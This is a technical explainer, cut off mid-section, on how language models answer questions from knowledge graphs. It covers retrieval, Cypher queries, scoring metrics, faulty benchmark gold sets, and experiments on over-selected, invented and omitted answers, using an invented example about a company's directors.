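# Hallucination and over-selection when language models answer from knowledge graphs, and how systems should signal uncertainty

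## How a language model answers questions from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities, which are named things such as people, companies, drugs and places. Each entity has its own node in the graph, and each fact is a triple made of a subject, a relation and an object. Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, use the triple (Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen), in which the relation "written by" links a novel to its author. Triples that share an entity form a network, so a program can go from the novel to Austen and then to other facts about her in the graph.

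Question answering over a knowledge graph means finding the entities that answer a question asked in ordinary language. Older systems queried the whole graph symbolically. According to *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026), most newer systems fetch a small part of the graph for each question, called the retrieved subgraph, and use a large language model as an answer extractor to pick the answers from it. The model can name something the graph does not contain, or pick entities that are in the graph but do not answer the question.

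Knowledge graphs were supposed to make language models more reliable. A language model on its own answers from parametric knowledge, which is what it remembers from training. Baek and colleagues argued that this memory is incomplete, wrong or outdated in places, that it is expensive to update, and that nobody can tell which remembered fact produced a given answer. Putting a triple in the prompt addresses all three problems, at least in principle. Editing a triple costs far less than retraining a model, and a reader can compare the answer with the fact. With the language models of 2023, their method beat comparable ways of prompting by up to 48 per cent on average. *Position* (2026), a paper on what graphs can do for language models, still recommends knowledge graphs against hallucination (fluent but false output) because their facts are explicit, structured and easy to update.

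Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, trace the modern sense of the term "knowledge graph" to Google's announcement of its own graph in 2012, and list Microsoft's Bing, Amazon, LinkedIn and Bloomberg among later adopters. Other graphs are open, such as Wikidata, which volunteers maintain. Kitzelmann (2026), in *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA*, uses Hetionet, a biomedical graph that can be used to answer questions of the form "Which compounds treat disease D?"

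### An invented example: the directors of Northgate Ltd

The company and the people in this example are invented. A user asks, "Who are the current directors of Northgate Ltd?" The graph contains these triples:

- (Ana Ruiz, director of, Northgate Ltd)
- (Tom Berg, director of, Northgate Ltd)
- (Paul Shaw, director of, Northgate Ltd)
- (Dana Cole, director of, Northgate Holdings)

Northgate Holdings is a different firm. Shaw has resigned from Northgate Ltd, but the graph has no end date for his directorship. Li Wen has joined the board but is not yet in the graph. The correct answer today is Ruiz, Berg and Li Wen. The extractor returns Ruiz, Shaw, Cole and Ivo Petrov, who is not in the graph.

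A system can interpret the absence of Li Wen in two ways. The open-world assumption treats a fact missing from the graph as unknown, while the closed-world assumption, which many classical database systems adopt, treats it as false. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a graph of Chilean transport that has no flight between Viña del Mar and Arica. Such a flight may still exist under the open-world assumption, but not under the closed-world one. They consider the open-world assumption the better default for large and incomplete graphs, although some parts of a graph may be complete enough for the closed-world assumption. Kitzelmann adds a second assumption, that every triple in the graph is true. The Northgate graph violates it because Shaw's triple is no longer true.

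### From the question to the answer

A system first has to find the node that the question is about, which is called entity linking. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses a simple method for questions that come without annotated entities. A language model extracts the names from the question, Wikidata's search service looks up each name, and the system takes the top result. This takes little computation, but every later step depends on the search ranking. Much research skips entity linking. For example, *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) follows earlier work in assuming that the question's entities are already matched to nodes, so scores obtained this way do not include linking errors. In the Northgate case, suppose that a search for "Northgate" finds both companies and the linker keeps both.

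The next step is retrieval. *UltRAG* (Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a graph the size of Wikidata has 116 million entities and 1.6 billion relations, too many to fit in any prompt. Even the triples attached to a single entity can be too many. Baek and colleagues found that for 27 per cent of the questions in WebQSP, a standard benchmark, more than 1,000 triples were attached to the entities in the question. Most such triples are irrelevant to the question. Baek and colleagues' filter converts the question and each triple into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, and keeps only the triples closest to the question.

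Sawczyn and colleagues use a different retrieval method. They expand outwards from the entity in the question, neighbour by neighbour, then prune the result with an algorithm that favours relevant material and penalises every extra link, leaving a compact, connected subgraph. Connection matters because the answer may lie several triples away from the starting entity, and the chain of triples that leads to it is called the answer path. The path from Northgate Ltd to each of its directors is one triple long, and the path to each director's home town would be two. Because the linker kept both companies, the retrieved subgraph in the example contains all four director triples, including Dana Cole's. It has no answer path to Li Wen, and no retriever could have supplied one.

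In some recent systems, the model helps search the graph. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods in which the model first plans a sequence of relations to follow, and others in which it explores the graph step by step, deciding after each step whether to continue or answer. Think-on-Graph, one of the step-by-step methods, can use knowledge stored in the model's parameters when it reaches its depth limit, so a graph-based system's answer need not come from the graph.

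The system then writes the triples out as text. Baek and colleagues print each one in brackets on its own line, above the question. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested whether a more careful layout helps. The test used six models, 125 questions, five orderings and seven formats, which ranged from plain sentences to machine-oriented syntax such as RDF/XML. Order made no measurable difference. Format mattered for questions one triple deep, where the spread between formats was 0.234 on a scale from 0 to 1, but hardly mattered at three triples, where the spread was 0.036. The difference at one triple corresponded to whether a format gave the relation a readable name. However, the shallow and deep questions came from separate benchmarks, so the smaller spread may not be due to depth.

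The extractor then reads the question, the triples and an instruction, and returns its answers. Many prompts include a grounding instruction, which tells the model to answer only from the supplied facts. Canedo compares this with a permissive prompt, which tells the model it can also use its own knowledge. A model can fail to follow a grounding instruction. Sawczyn and colleagues go further and restrict the output to nodes from the retrieved subgraph or the word "unknown". That restriction would have kept Ivo Petrov out of the Northgate answer, but not Shaw or Cole, who are both in the subgraph.

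Parametric knowledge can also help the extractor without anyone noticing. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six systems on graphs whose entities were labelled with either their ordinary names or arbitrary numbers, so that "Barack Obama" became 39. The systems scored consistently higher with the names, which Zhou and colleagues think suggests that the models rely on memorised facts. Some of the gain could instead come from readable names showing whether a node is a person or a currency, but the official identifiers of Freebase, an older open graph, helped no more than random numbers did.

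Finally, the system presents the result, often as a sentence: "The current directors of Northgate Ltd are Ana Ruiz, Paul Shaw, Dana Cole and Ivo Petrov." All four names look equally well supported. Some pipelines also return evidence, as with Canedo's strict prompt, which requires the model to quote the triples it used. Here that would help with Cole, whose triple names the wrong company, and with Petrov, who has no triple to quote, but not with Shaw, whose triple would look correct.

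### Translating the question into a query

The main alternative is to have the model translate the question into a formal query and let the database find the answers. SPARQL is the usual query language for graphs made of plain triples. Cypher serves property graphs, in which nodes and links can carry details of their own, such as a start date. For the Northgate question a Cypher query could look like this:

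```
MATCH (p:Person)-[:DIRECTOR_OF]->(:Company {name: 'Northgate Ltd'})
RETURN p.name
```

The database returns Ruiz, Berg and Shaw. This list matches the graph exactly, so nobody is missing and neither Cole nor Petrov can appear. But it still includes a director who has in fact left and omits one who has joined. According to Kitzelmann, queries give precise, checkable answers but fail easily on complicated or incomplete graphs, while a model that reads the graph handles gaps better but offers no guarantee.

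An exact result also answers the question only if the query is right. Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on four benchmarks covering 19 graphs in *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation*. They gave the models a description of each graph's structure and asked for Cypher queries, with partial credit for partly correct results. Both models averaged about 78.5 out of 100, with benchmark averages from 63 to 89. On a graph of companies, the one most like the Northgate case, they scored 89 and 88.

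Some wrong queries fail visibly, but others run and return a plausible answer. In an example from *CypherGuard* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the question is how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with. The graph stores each of these relations twice, once in each direction, and the model's query ignores direction, so it counts every country twice without raising an error. *KG2Cypher* (2026), on systems for company data, describes models that invent internal identifiers for entities or choose a plausible but wrong relation, such as the number of episodes instead of an episode's position in a series.

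A query can also return no results. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a question about who published the book *Writers & Lovers*. The model linked the right book, but Wikidata had no publisher for it. Liu and colleagues note that an empty result can also be the correct answer or come from a misread question.

Even when the query is right, a language model often writes the final answer. LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, has a ready-made component that generates a Cypher query, runs it and passes the rows to a model to phrase as an answer. The default prompt in LangChain's *create_neptune_opencypher_qa_chain* describes those rows as "authoritative, you must never doubt it", and instructs the model not to mention that its answer is based on them. The database company Neo4j takes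 a similar position in its developer course, but its *Authoritative Answers* adds a condition, that the results will answer the question as long as the query is semantically correct. The query that doubled the count of Germany's partners fails that condition, and a model phrasing the number cannot detect the error. Developers can avoid the rewording by using a setting, documented in LangChain's *Neo4j Cypher graph QA*, that returns the database rows unchanged.

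### Scoring a list of answers

Benchmarks compare the names a system returns with the gold answers, the set that the benchmark counts as correct. Write P for the returned set, A for the gold set and |P ∩ A| for the number of names in both. The definitions in Zhou and colleagues are then, for one question:

- Precision = |P ∩ A| / |P|, the share of returned names that are correct.
- Recall = |P ∩ A| / |A|, the share of correct names that the system returned.
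- F1 = 2|P ∩ A| / (|P| + |A|), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

A benchmark score is the average over all questions. Exact match is stricter, giving 1 if the predicted and correct answer sets are identical and 0 otherwise. Hits@1, which comes from systems that rank their candidates, is properly the share of questions for which the top-ranked candidate is correct.

The gold answers for Northgate are its actual directors: Ruiz, Berg and Li Wen. The extractor returned four names, of which only Ruiz is correct. The query returned three names, of which Ruiz and Berg are correct.

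| Measure | Extractor: Ruiz, Shaw, Cole, Petrov | Query: Ruiz, Berg, Shaw |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Recall | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| F1 | 2/7 (about 0.29) | 2/3 (about 0.67) |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Hits@1 | 1 | 1 |

Hits@1 gives the extractor a score of 1 because Ruiz comes first, and the three wrong names after her don't lower it. In practice the measure is often even looser. Zhou and colleagues read the code behind three well-known systems whose papers report Hits@1 and found no ranking in any of them. Two of the three counted a question as correct if a gold answer occurred anywhere in the generated text. Under that rule, the extractor would still have scored 1 if it had put Petrov first or added twenty more names. Zhou and colleagues call the share of questions with at least one correct answer in the returned set Hits@Any.

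The choice of gold answers affects scores as much as the formula does. In *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Abdallah, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) point out that traditional work in this field assumes a closed world, in which the answer must exist in the graph. Zhou and colleagues report that the builders of WebQSP and similar benchmarks kept only questions for which a query on the graph returned an answer. A benchmark made that way from the Northgate graph would have Ruiz, Berg and Shaw as its gold answers. The query would then score 1 on every measure, and the extractor's F1 would double to 4/7 because Shaw would count as correct.

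## What counts as an invented or an over-selected answer

F1 and exact match show that a list of answers is wrong, but not what kind of error it contains. An invented answer is false and appears nowhere in the retrieved subgraph. An over-selected answer is an entity in the retrieved subgraph that the extractor returns even though the entity does not answer the question. An omitted answer is a correct answer that the extractor does not return.

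Write P again for the set of returned names, V for the entities in the retrieved subgraph, and T for the names that truly answer the question. Then:

- Invented answers are in P, but in neither V nor T.
- Over-selected answers are in both P and V, but not in T.
- Omitted answers are in T, but not in P.

Benchmark builders can't access T directly, so they use a gold set instead, which may differ from T. The names in the Northgate example fall into the following groups.

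| Name | Returned | In the subgraph | Director today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | yes | yes | yes | Correct |
| Paul Shaw | yes | yes | no | Over-selected |
| Dana Cole | yes | yes | no | Over-selected |
| Ivo Petrov | yes | no | no | Invented |
| Tom Berg | no | yes | yes | Omitted |
| Li Wen | no | no | yes | Omitted |

Errors with the same label can have different causes. The extractor misread Cole's triple, and Shaw's was out of date. Of the two omitted directors, the system could have found only Berg.

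Whether a wrong answer counts as invented or over-selected also depends on the retriever. If the linker had dropped Northgate Holdings, Cole would not have been in the subgraph, and the same wrong answer would have counted as invented. A system that retrieves more will therefore tend to give fewer invented answers and more over-selected ones, even if its lists are no better.

### Truth and support

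The word "hallucination" conflates whether an answer is true with whether the evidence supports it. Here, evidence supports an answer if the subgraph contains a triple, or a chain of triples, that gives the fact the question asks for. An answer can be true or false and supported or unsupported, which makes four combinations. Li Wen's place in the table is based on the assumption that the model had named Li Wen from memory.

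| | The subgraph supports it | The subgraph does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Ana Ruiz | Li Wen |
| False | Paul Shaw | Dana Cole, Ivo Petrov |

A check against the subgraph would accept Shaw and reject Li Wen, although Li Wen is on today's board and Shaw is not. The check also cannot distinguish Li Wen, a correct answer, from Petrov, an incorrect one, because neither has a triple. Under the open-world assumption, a missing triple does not make an answer false, so both names are unsupported, meaning that the evidence neither backs nor contradicts them.

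Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as hallucination. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term once meant output that wasn't grounded in the model's input, and widened to cover factual errors in general as models became more capable. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps both senses under separate names. Factuality hallucinations conflict with established knowledge, while faithfulness hallucinations include content that goes beyond what the system retrieved. By these definitions, Shaw is a factuality hallucination, and Li Wen, though a real director, is a faithfulness hallucination.

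*HalluLens* (2025) would limit the term "hallucination" to inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and treat errors about the world separately, as a matter of factuality. Answering Shaw would then be a factual error, not a hallucination. Answering Li Wen would be neither, provided the model had learned of the appointment in training. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts a true statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it, so a lucky guess would qualify. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) counts both false and unverified statements, but only when the model presents them without qualifying language. If a model named Li Wen but added that the database had no record of the appointment, its answer would not be a hallucination under this definition.

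Because the definitions differ this much, two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing. In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2024) point out that when a test accepts only a fixed set of answers, a wrong answer can come from bad retrieval or from fabrication, and accuracy and precision don't distinguish the two.

Correct answers have a similar problem, because the model may have remembered them. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore sorts answers by how the system reached them. In the "structured" state, graph operations produce the final answer without using the model's memory. In the "synthesis" state, the model uses its own knowledge to choose among candidates from the graph. In the "parametric" state, the answer comes from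 memory alone. An extractor that reads a subgraph and picks names from it fits the description of synthesis, so a correct name may come from the model's memory even when it appears in the graph.

### Wrong choices from inside the graph

The best counts of over-selection come from the data that Sawczyn and colleagues built to train KG-Guard, a detector of wrong answers. They ran the prompting method of Baek and colleagues on three benchmarks. WebQSP contains real search queries about facts in Freebase. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) makes WebQSP questions harder by adding conditions to their database queries, and crowdworkers put the new queries into natural language. PUGG is a Polish benchmark built on Wikidata. The researchers used Meta's Llama-4-Scout as the main answering model and repeated the work with two other open models, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT OSS 20B.

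Their labelling rule is simple. Each returned entity gets its own label, which is "factual" if the entity is in the gold set and "hallucinated" if it is not. The rule makes no use of the triples, so it tests truth, as far as the gold set records it, and not support. The results for Llama-4-Scout on the test questions were:

| Benchmark | Questions | Wrong | Correct | Abstained | Wrong, leaving out abstentions |
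|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 1,628 | 46.2% | 47.9% | 5.8% | 49.1% |
| CWQ | 3,531 | 55.1% | 21.7% | 23.1% | 71.7% |
| PUGG | 1,081 | 62.9% | 24.9% | 12.2% | 71.6% |

The middle three percentages are shares of all entries. A list of five names counts as five entries and an abstention as one, so abstention looks rarer than it was. The model abstained on 17 per cent of the questions in WebQSP, 38 per cent in CWQ and 21 per cent in PUGG.

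The pipeline restricted Llama-4-Scout to entities in the retrieved subgraph, so P had to lie inside V and the model could not invent answers. If the gold sets are right, every wrong answer in the table is therefore a wrong selection. This kind of restriction does not limit over-selection.

The restriction may even cause some of the wrong selections. If the subgraph lacks an answer that the model learned in training, the model has to abstain or name something else. Measuring how often it names something else would require running the same model without the restriction. The restriction also excludes true answers that the retriever missed, such as Li Wen. A wrong entity from the graph is arguably harder for a user to catch than an invented one, because it is real and has triples of its own.

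These shares vary with the model. Sawczyn and colleagues also scored a baseline that gives every answer the more common label, and its scores let us estimate roughly how many answers were wrong. With GPT OSS 20B, about 55 per cent of returned names were wrong on CWQ and 62 per cent on PUGG. With Gemma 4 E4B, about 60 per cent were wrong on PUGG. In the validation data, correct names outnumbered wrong ones for both models on WebQSP and for Gemma on CWQ. These error shares are all lower than Llama-4-Scout's, though a model can also lower its error share by abstaining more.

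Changing the rest of the pipeline helped less. A simpler retriever, which kept the 100 triples closest in meaning to the question, slightly raised the shares of wrong answers, to about 52, 75 and 74 per cent. In a system with a model fine-tuned to pick answers from the subgraph, the shares were 52, 70 and 75 per cent. None of these models is close to the best models of late 2026, and stronger ones may well choose better.

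### Errors with the answer in view

The model could have avoided some of the wrong selections only by abstaining, because the subgraph contained no gold answer. Retrieval coverage, the share of questions with at least one gold answer among the retrieved entities, was between 40 and 63 per cent on the test questions.

| Benchmark | Gold answer in subgraph | Abstained when absent | Abstained when present | Names wrong when present |
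|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 63.0% | 39.1% | 3.6% | 38.7% |
| CWQ | 39.9% | 55.4% | 11.2% | 42.4% |
| PUGG | 47.7% | 39.6% | 1.0% | 42.5% |

When the gold answer was absent, every name the model returned was wrong by definition, yet it abstained on only 39 to 55 per cent of those questions. The last column shows over-selection more clearly. When the subgraph contained a correct answer, about four in ten of the returned names were still wrong, and the model almost never abstained on WebQSP or PUGG.

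Assuming that the last column counts names and not questions, combining these rates with the overall shares gives a rough split of the errors. About two-thirds of the wrong names on WebQSP came from questions with a gold answer in the subgraph. On CWQ and PUGG, about 70 per cent came from questions where retrieval had found no gold answer. Better retrieval would therefore help more on CWQ and PUGG, and better selection would help more on WebQSP.

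These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, questions whose answers are missing from the subgraph may also be harder in other ways, and only an experiment that deliberately removes the evidence can separate the two effects. Second, an answer counts as "present" if its node is in the subgraph, even if the answer path is not. Tom Berg, for example, might be the right answer but appear only in an unrelated triple as the owner of a house, which gives the model no reason to choose him.

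### Short lists with wrong names

A model can over-select even when it returns too few names. On the WebQSP training questions, the model gave 3.3 answers on average, while the gold sets averaged 11.5. About half of its answers were wrong, so an average list missed about ten gold answers. On CWQ and PUGG, it averaged 1.7 names on the test questions, close to the gold averages of 1.9 and 1.8, but most of the names were wrong.

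The WebQSP averages exaggerate the usual shortfall because some of its gold lists are extremely long. The list for "the book written by Charles Darwin" has 153 entries, of which only 94 are distinct. Average recall per question on WebQSP, before correction by the detector, was 63 per cent, much better than the totals suggest. The model also could not have returned every gold answer, because the subgraphs retrieved for the training questions averaged only 15.5 entities and lacked many of the gold answers.

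Models can also omit answers that are in the prompt. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on a medical graph with 129,000 entities and 8.1 million relations. They gave it both text descriptions of entities and triples. In the setup they examined most closely, the prompts contained a total of 237 correct answer entities. The model named 136 of them (57 per cent) and left out 101.

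Finding more of the correct entities did not put more of them in the final answer. When Chen and colleagues widened the graph search, the share of correct entities it found rose from 55 to 84 per cent, but the share that reached the answer stayed between 45 and 48 per cent. The text search had already found many of the same entities, so the two searches' combined coverage rose less, from 78 to 84 per cent.

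One of the three explanations they suggest is an entity's position in the prompt. The model named 86 per cent of the correct entities that first appeared in the opening tenth of the prompt, but only 26 per cent of those that first appeared between 30 and 40 per cent of the way through. It named none of the 19 that ranked below fiftieth in order of appearance. However, the effect of position is hard to isolate here, because the text descriptions came before the triples and the model never named an entity that appeared only in the triples. Early entities therefore also had fuller descriptions, and had probably matched the question better. Canedo reordered the evidence on other questions and found no measurable effect.

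Their next explanation is that the model tends to choose well-known terms. A user with swollen, inflamed gums asked which disease it could be. The gold set had 21 diseases. The prompt included 18 of them, and the model named four. It took the first three listed, skipped three specialised forms of periodontitis, and then took the seventh, plain "periodontitis". Chen and colleagues compare this with a clinician suggesting likely diagnoses, and the user may not have wanted the other 14, which included gingival cancer.

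The third explanation concerns grammar. Another query, about experimental drugs for high blood pressure, was worded in the singular: "What is an investigational adrenergic alpha-1 receptor antagonist". All 14 gold answers were in the prompt, some very near the start, but the model named only one. Chen and colleagues think the singular wording led the model to give a single answer, and contrast this with the "plural phrasing" of the gum question. But the gum question is also singular ("Which disease"), so these two cases do little to establish the point. The gold set is also questionable because it includes doxazosin, a drug that doctors have prescribed for decades and that few pharmacologists would call investigational.

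### When the gold answers are wrong

Errors in a gold set can cause any labelling rule that relies on it to mislabel answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 question–answer pairs from 16 benchmarks by hand. Two annotators reviewed each pair independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. The paper reports an average factual correctness of 57 per cent, although the rates it lists for each benchmark average nearer 56. These rates ranged from 20 per cent for MetaQA, which covers films, to 99 per cent for FreeBaseQA, a set of trivia questions.

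Two of the three benchmarks behind the KG-Guard data scored poorly in an audit, WebQSP at 52 per cent and CWQ at 49 per cent. The WebQSP sample had only 100 questions, so the true figure could plausibly be from 42 to 62 per cent. The audit did not include PUGG, which has the highest share of wrong answers in the KG-Guard data.

It would be a mistake to conclude that half of the "hallucinations" on WebQSP are really correct answers. Bad gold answers distort the labels in both directions, depending on the fault:

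- Incomplete gold sets make over-selection look more common than it is. A question in the GraphQuestions benchmark asks which heraldic supporters the British coat of arms includes, and the gold set has the lion but not the unicorn. An extractor that returned both would get one "hallucinated" label for a correct answer.
- Outdated gold sets can hide errors. WebQSP's answer to who is president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Freebase stopped changing that same year, so an extractor that reads it will probably return Humala and get a "factual" label.
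- Plainly wrong gold answers do both. WebQSP gives "2005" as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis. An extractor that found the right town would get a "hallucinated" label, and one that returned the year would get a "factual" one.

Zhang and colleagues also count vague and unanswerable questions as faults. One example asks what George Wilson does for a living, though several well-known people and characters have that name. For such questions, there may be no correct way to decide which names are over-selected.

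Differences in wording cause further false alarms when systems answer in free text. For example, exact matching rejects "Australian dollar" if the gold answer is "AUD". Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,787 questions and used a second language model to check whether rejected answers meant the same as the gold ones. With this check, GPT-4o's accuracy without a graph rose from 45 to 54 per cent. If the second model judged correctly, nearly a sixth of GPT-4o's apparent errors were correct answers worded differently. The KG-Guard labels largely avoid this problem because they are based on comparing entities in the graph rather than strings of text.

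The new benchmark also gives some idea of how many errors remain when the labels are good. A manual check of 300 of its questions found 96 per cent correct. When GPT-4o received exactly the triples needed for each question, its precision was 93 per cent and its recall 85 per cent, counting answers that meant the same as the gold answer as correct. Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, reached a precision of 78 per cent. Wrong names were therefore much rarer than the four in ten that Llama-4-Scout returned when its input contained a gold answer, but cleaner labels are only one difference between the two tests. The supporting triples also contained few entities that could mislead the model, whereas a real retriever brings in many. Someone would have to check the returned names by hand to find out how much of the 46.2 per cent on WebQSP is real over-selection.

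## What models do when the needed fact is missing

The Northgate extractor could not have found Li Wen in its subgraph, because the graph has no triple for the appointment. In other cases the graph has the fact but the retriever misses it. Either way, the model receives a question and triples that do not answer it.

El Khatib and Difallah (2026) note in *Explore-over-Graph* that public graphs cover some classes of entity better than others, and that rarely mentioned entities have gaps of their own. Graphs that software extracts from text can also split related facts across unconnected nodes. In an example from Gao and Metaxas (2026), *Beyond Explicit Edges*, an extraction tool processed an article on butterflies and made separate nodes for "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies". Unless a triple links them, a search that starts at "butterfly" cannot reach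 a fact stored under "adult butterflies". Merging the nodes would cause other errors, such as attributing egg-laying to all butterflies.

In Canedo's test set, for example, retrieval failed for the question "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?" because entity linking matched the wrong Alexander. The prompt contained triples about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. Such failures are more likely when the answer path is longer. All 46 subgraphs for questions one triple deep contained every gold answer, but only 4 of 11 did for questions four triples deep, even though Canedo built the subgraphs from the benchmarks' own queries.

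A model that lacks the needed fact can return "unknown", answer from parametric knowledge, or pick an entity from the prompt. Asked for Northgate's newest director, it could decline to answer, recall Li Wen from a news article in its training data, or name Dana Cole from the prompt. Only abstaining rules out a false answer. But according to *Twin Worlds* (2026), even large models often fail to abstain when they should, and developers train them mainly to do well on benchmarks, not to recognise their own limits. Llama-4-Scout's record in the KG-Guard data is one example of this failure to abstain.

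The model can pick a strange entity instead. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the question asked for the source of an estimate of the number of mortgages in New York City. The retriever found nothing about mortgages but found triples that connected the city to Pace University through a phone number, and the system answered "Pace University".

### Answering from another question's facts

Canedo's experiments, published in September 2026, are the most detailed test of what happens when the right facts are absent. Canedo tested six models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 125 questions about entities in Wikidata. For each question, Canedo used the benchmark's own database query, rather than a retriever, to build a subgraph of 50 triples containing the answer path and other true facts about nearby entities.

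Each model answered under the strict prompt, which contains the grounding instruction, and the permissive one, which also lets the model use its own knowledge. Canedo then gave each question the subgraph of a different question to imitate a complete retrieval failure. The F1 here compares words, so an answer that shares some words with the gold answer gets partial credit.

| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
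|---|---|---|
| The question's own subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 (different prompt) |

The bottom right figure comes from a third prompt, which simply asked the model to answer to the best of its knowledge.

Under the strict prompt, a model that follows the instructions should score near zero, since the supplied facts do not contain the answer. Canedo attributes the low strict score to models declining to answer, but also warns that models do not detect a wrong subgraph. The F1 scores cannot show whether the models correctly declined or made the serious error of answering from the wrong facts, because F1 gives zero both to "unknown" and to a wrong name, and the paper does not report how often the models abstained.

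The permissive score of 0.231 came almost entirely from the model's memory. With the wrong subgraph in the prompt, the model scored 0.551 on questions it could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest.

That split matters most for private graphs, such as a company's customer records or parts list. A model cannot have memorised those facts, so nearly every question would belong to the 0.006 group. When retrieval fails on such a graph, letting the model use other knowledge will not help, and any name it gives is likely to be wrong. This is an inference from public data, since the models had almost certainly seen the Wikidata entities in training. A model can also score zero unaided because a question about a famous entity is hard, not because the entity was missing from its training data.

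It is less clear whether wrong facts are worse than no facts. The average score fell from 0.299 without facts to 0.231 with wrong ones, but the two conditions used different prompts, which could account for some or all of the fall. The direction also varied by model. GPT-5 rose from 0.334 to 0.387 and GPT-5 Mini from 0.282 to 0.356, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell close to zero, with Haiku at 0.027.

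The swap also doesn't measure resistance to an attack, because it removes the right evidence while adding irrelevant evidence, and nobody chose the new triples to mislead. Canedo still recommends controlling who can write to a graph, because a false triple can reach the prompt without any suspicious text around it.

### The effect of the grounding instruction

The grounding instruction had the largest effect in Canedo's study when the prompt contained no facts. Models scored 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts and 0.299 when told to answer as best they could. A different wording of the strict instruction gave 0.019, so the effect does not depend on one phrasing. In a working system, when retrieval returns nothing, the strict instruction prevents most answers from memory, including the correct ones.

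The same effect produced a false result in Canedo's early analysis, which the paper retracts. The original comparison gave one group of prompts the correct subgraph and the strict instruction. The other group had no facts, so leaving out the instruction seemed reasonable. The graph appeared to help on shallow questions and hurt on deep ones, lowering F1 by 0.082 at three triples and by 0.338 at four. Canedo first took this as evidence that graph facts in text form interfere with longer chains of reasoning.

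But the two groups differed in their instructions as well as their facts. Only the group without a graph could use its memory. When both groups had the strict instruction, the apparent harm disappeared:

| Depth of question | Questions | No facts | Correct subgraph | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One triple | 46 | 0.014 | 0.823 | 0.809 |
| Two triples | 36 | 0.046 | 0.567 | 0.521 |
| Three triples | 29 | 0.044 | 0.311 | 0.268 |
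| Four triples | 12 | 0.061 | 0.208 | 0.147 |

The gain at four triples is uncertain. Seven of the 12 questions showed no benefit, and without the two largest gains the average would be 0.028.

Despite the retraction, a graph may still do harm in some cases. With the permissive prompt, models scored 0.425 on the four-triple questions with the graph and 0.545 without it. But that comparison also used mismatched prompts, and only 4 of the 12 subgraphs contained the answer. Missing answers could plausibly explain much of the poor performance on deep questions. For the shallow questions, which came from LC-QuAD 2.0, 76 of the 82 subgraphs contained all the gold answers, compared with only 16 of the 43 for the deep questions, which came from QALD-10. When a strict instruction is paired with an incomplete subgraph, a model can't give the full answer without breaking the instruction, even if it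 could do so from memory.

Canedo's design cannot measure how much the instruction lowers scores when retrieval succeeds, which is what most developers would like to know. The strict prompt requires a line that begins with "Answer:", while the permissive prompt leaves the format open, and models usually replied to it in prose. The scoring program searches for the "Answer:" line and, if there is none, tries to extract an answer from the free text. The permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher with that second step switched on, but the strict prompt scored 0.039 higher with it switched off. Both differences were statistically significant, so collecting more data would not settle which is right. The gap between 0.579 and 0.627 in the earlier table is therefore not evidence about the instruction. A fair test would need the same output format in both prompts and a scorer checked on both kinds of reply.

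In one part of the comparison, the strict prompt scored higher under both scoring methods. On the 48 questions that the models could not answer at all unaided, it led by 0.012 with the second step and by 0.090 without it. The instruction would plausibly do little harm on a private graph, where the model has no relevant memory to suppress, but these figures are weak support for that because they also include the effect of the output format.

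Other changes to the prompt did not help much:

- Asking for the evidence before the answer slightly increased the share of cited triples that were really in the prompt, by 0.028, but lowered F1 by 0.021.
- Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.04 on questions two to four triples deep.
- Splitting a question into steps and supplying only the triples for each step gave an F1 of 0.520, against 0.578 with all the triples at once.

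In these tests of all six models, about 15 per cent of the triples that the models cited across the text formats did not match anything in the prompt. Some of those mismatches may be faults in the matching, as Canedo found with Cypher, but a quoted triple does not prove that the graph contains it.

### Irrelevant facts around the answer path

A retriever can also fail by bringing back too much. Canedo tested this by keeping the answer path in the prompt and replacing 0, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the other triples with triples from another question's subgraph. Each prompt still had 50 triples, and the answer path took up 23 of them on average, so even replacing all the others left about half of the prompt relevant. The test covered only four of the six models, and the paper does not name those four.

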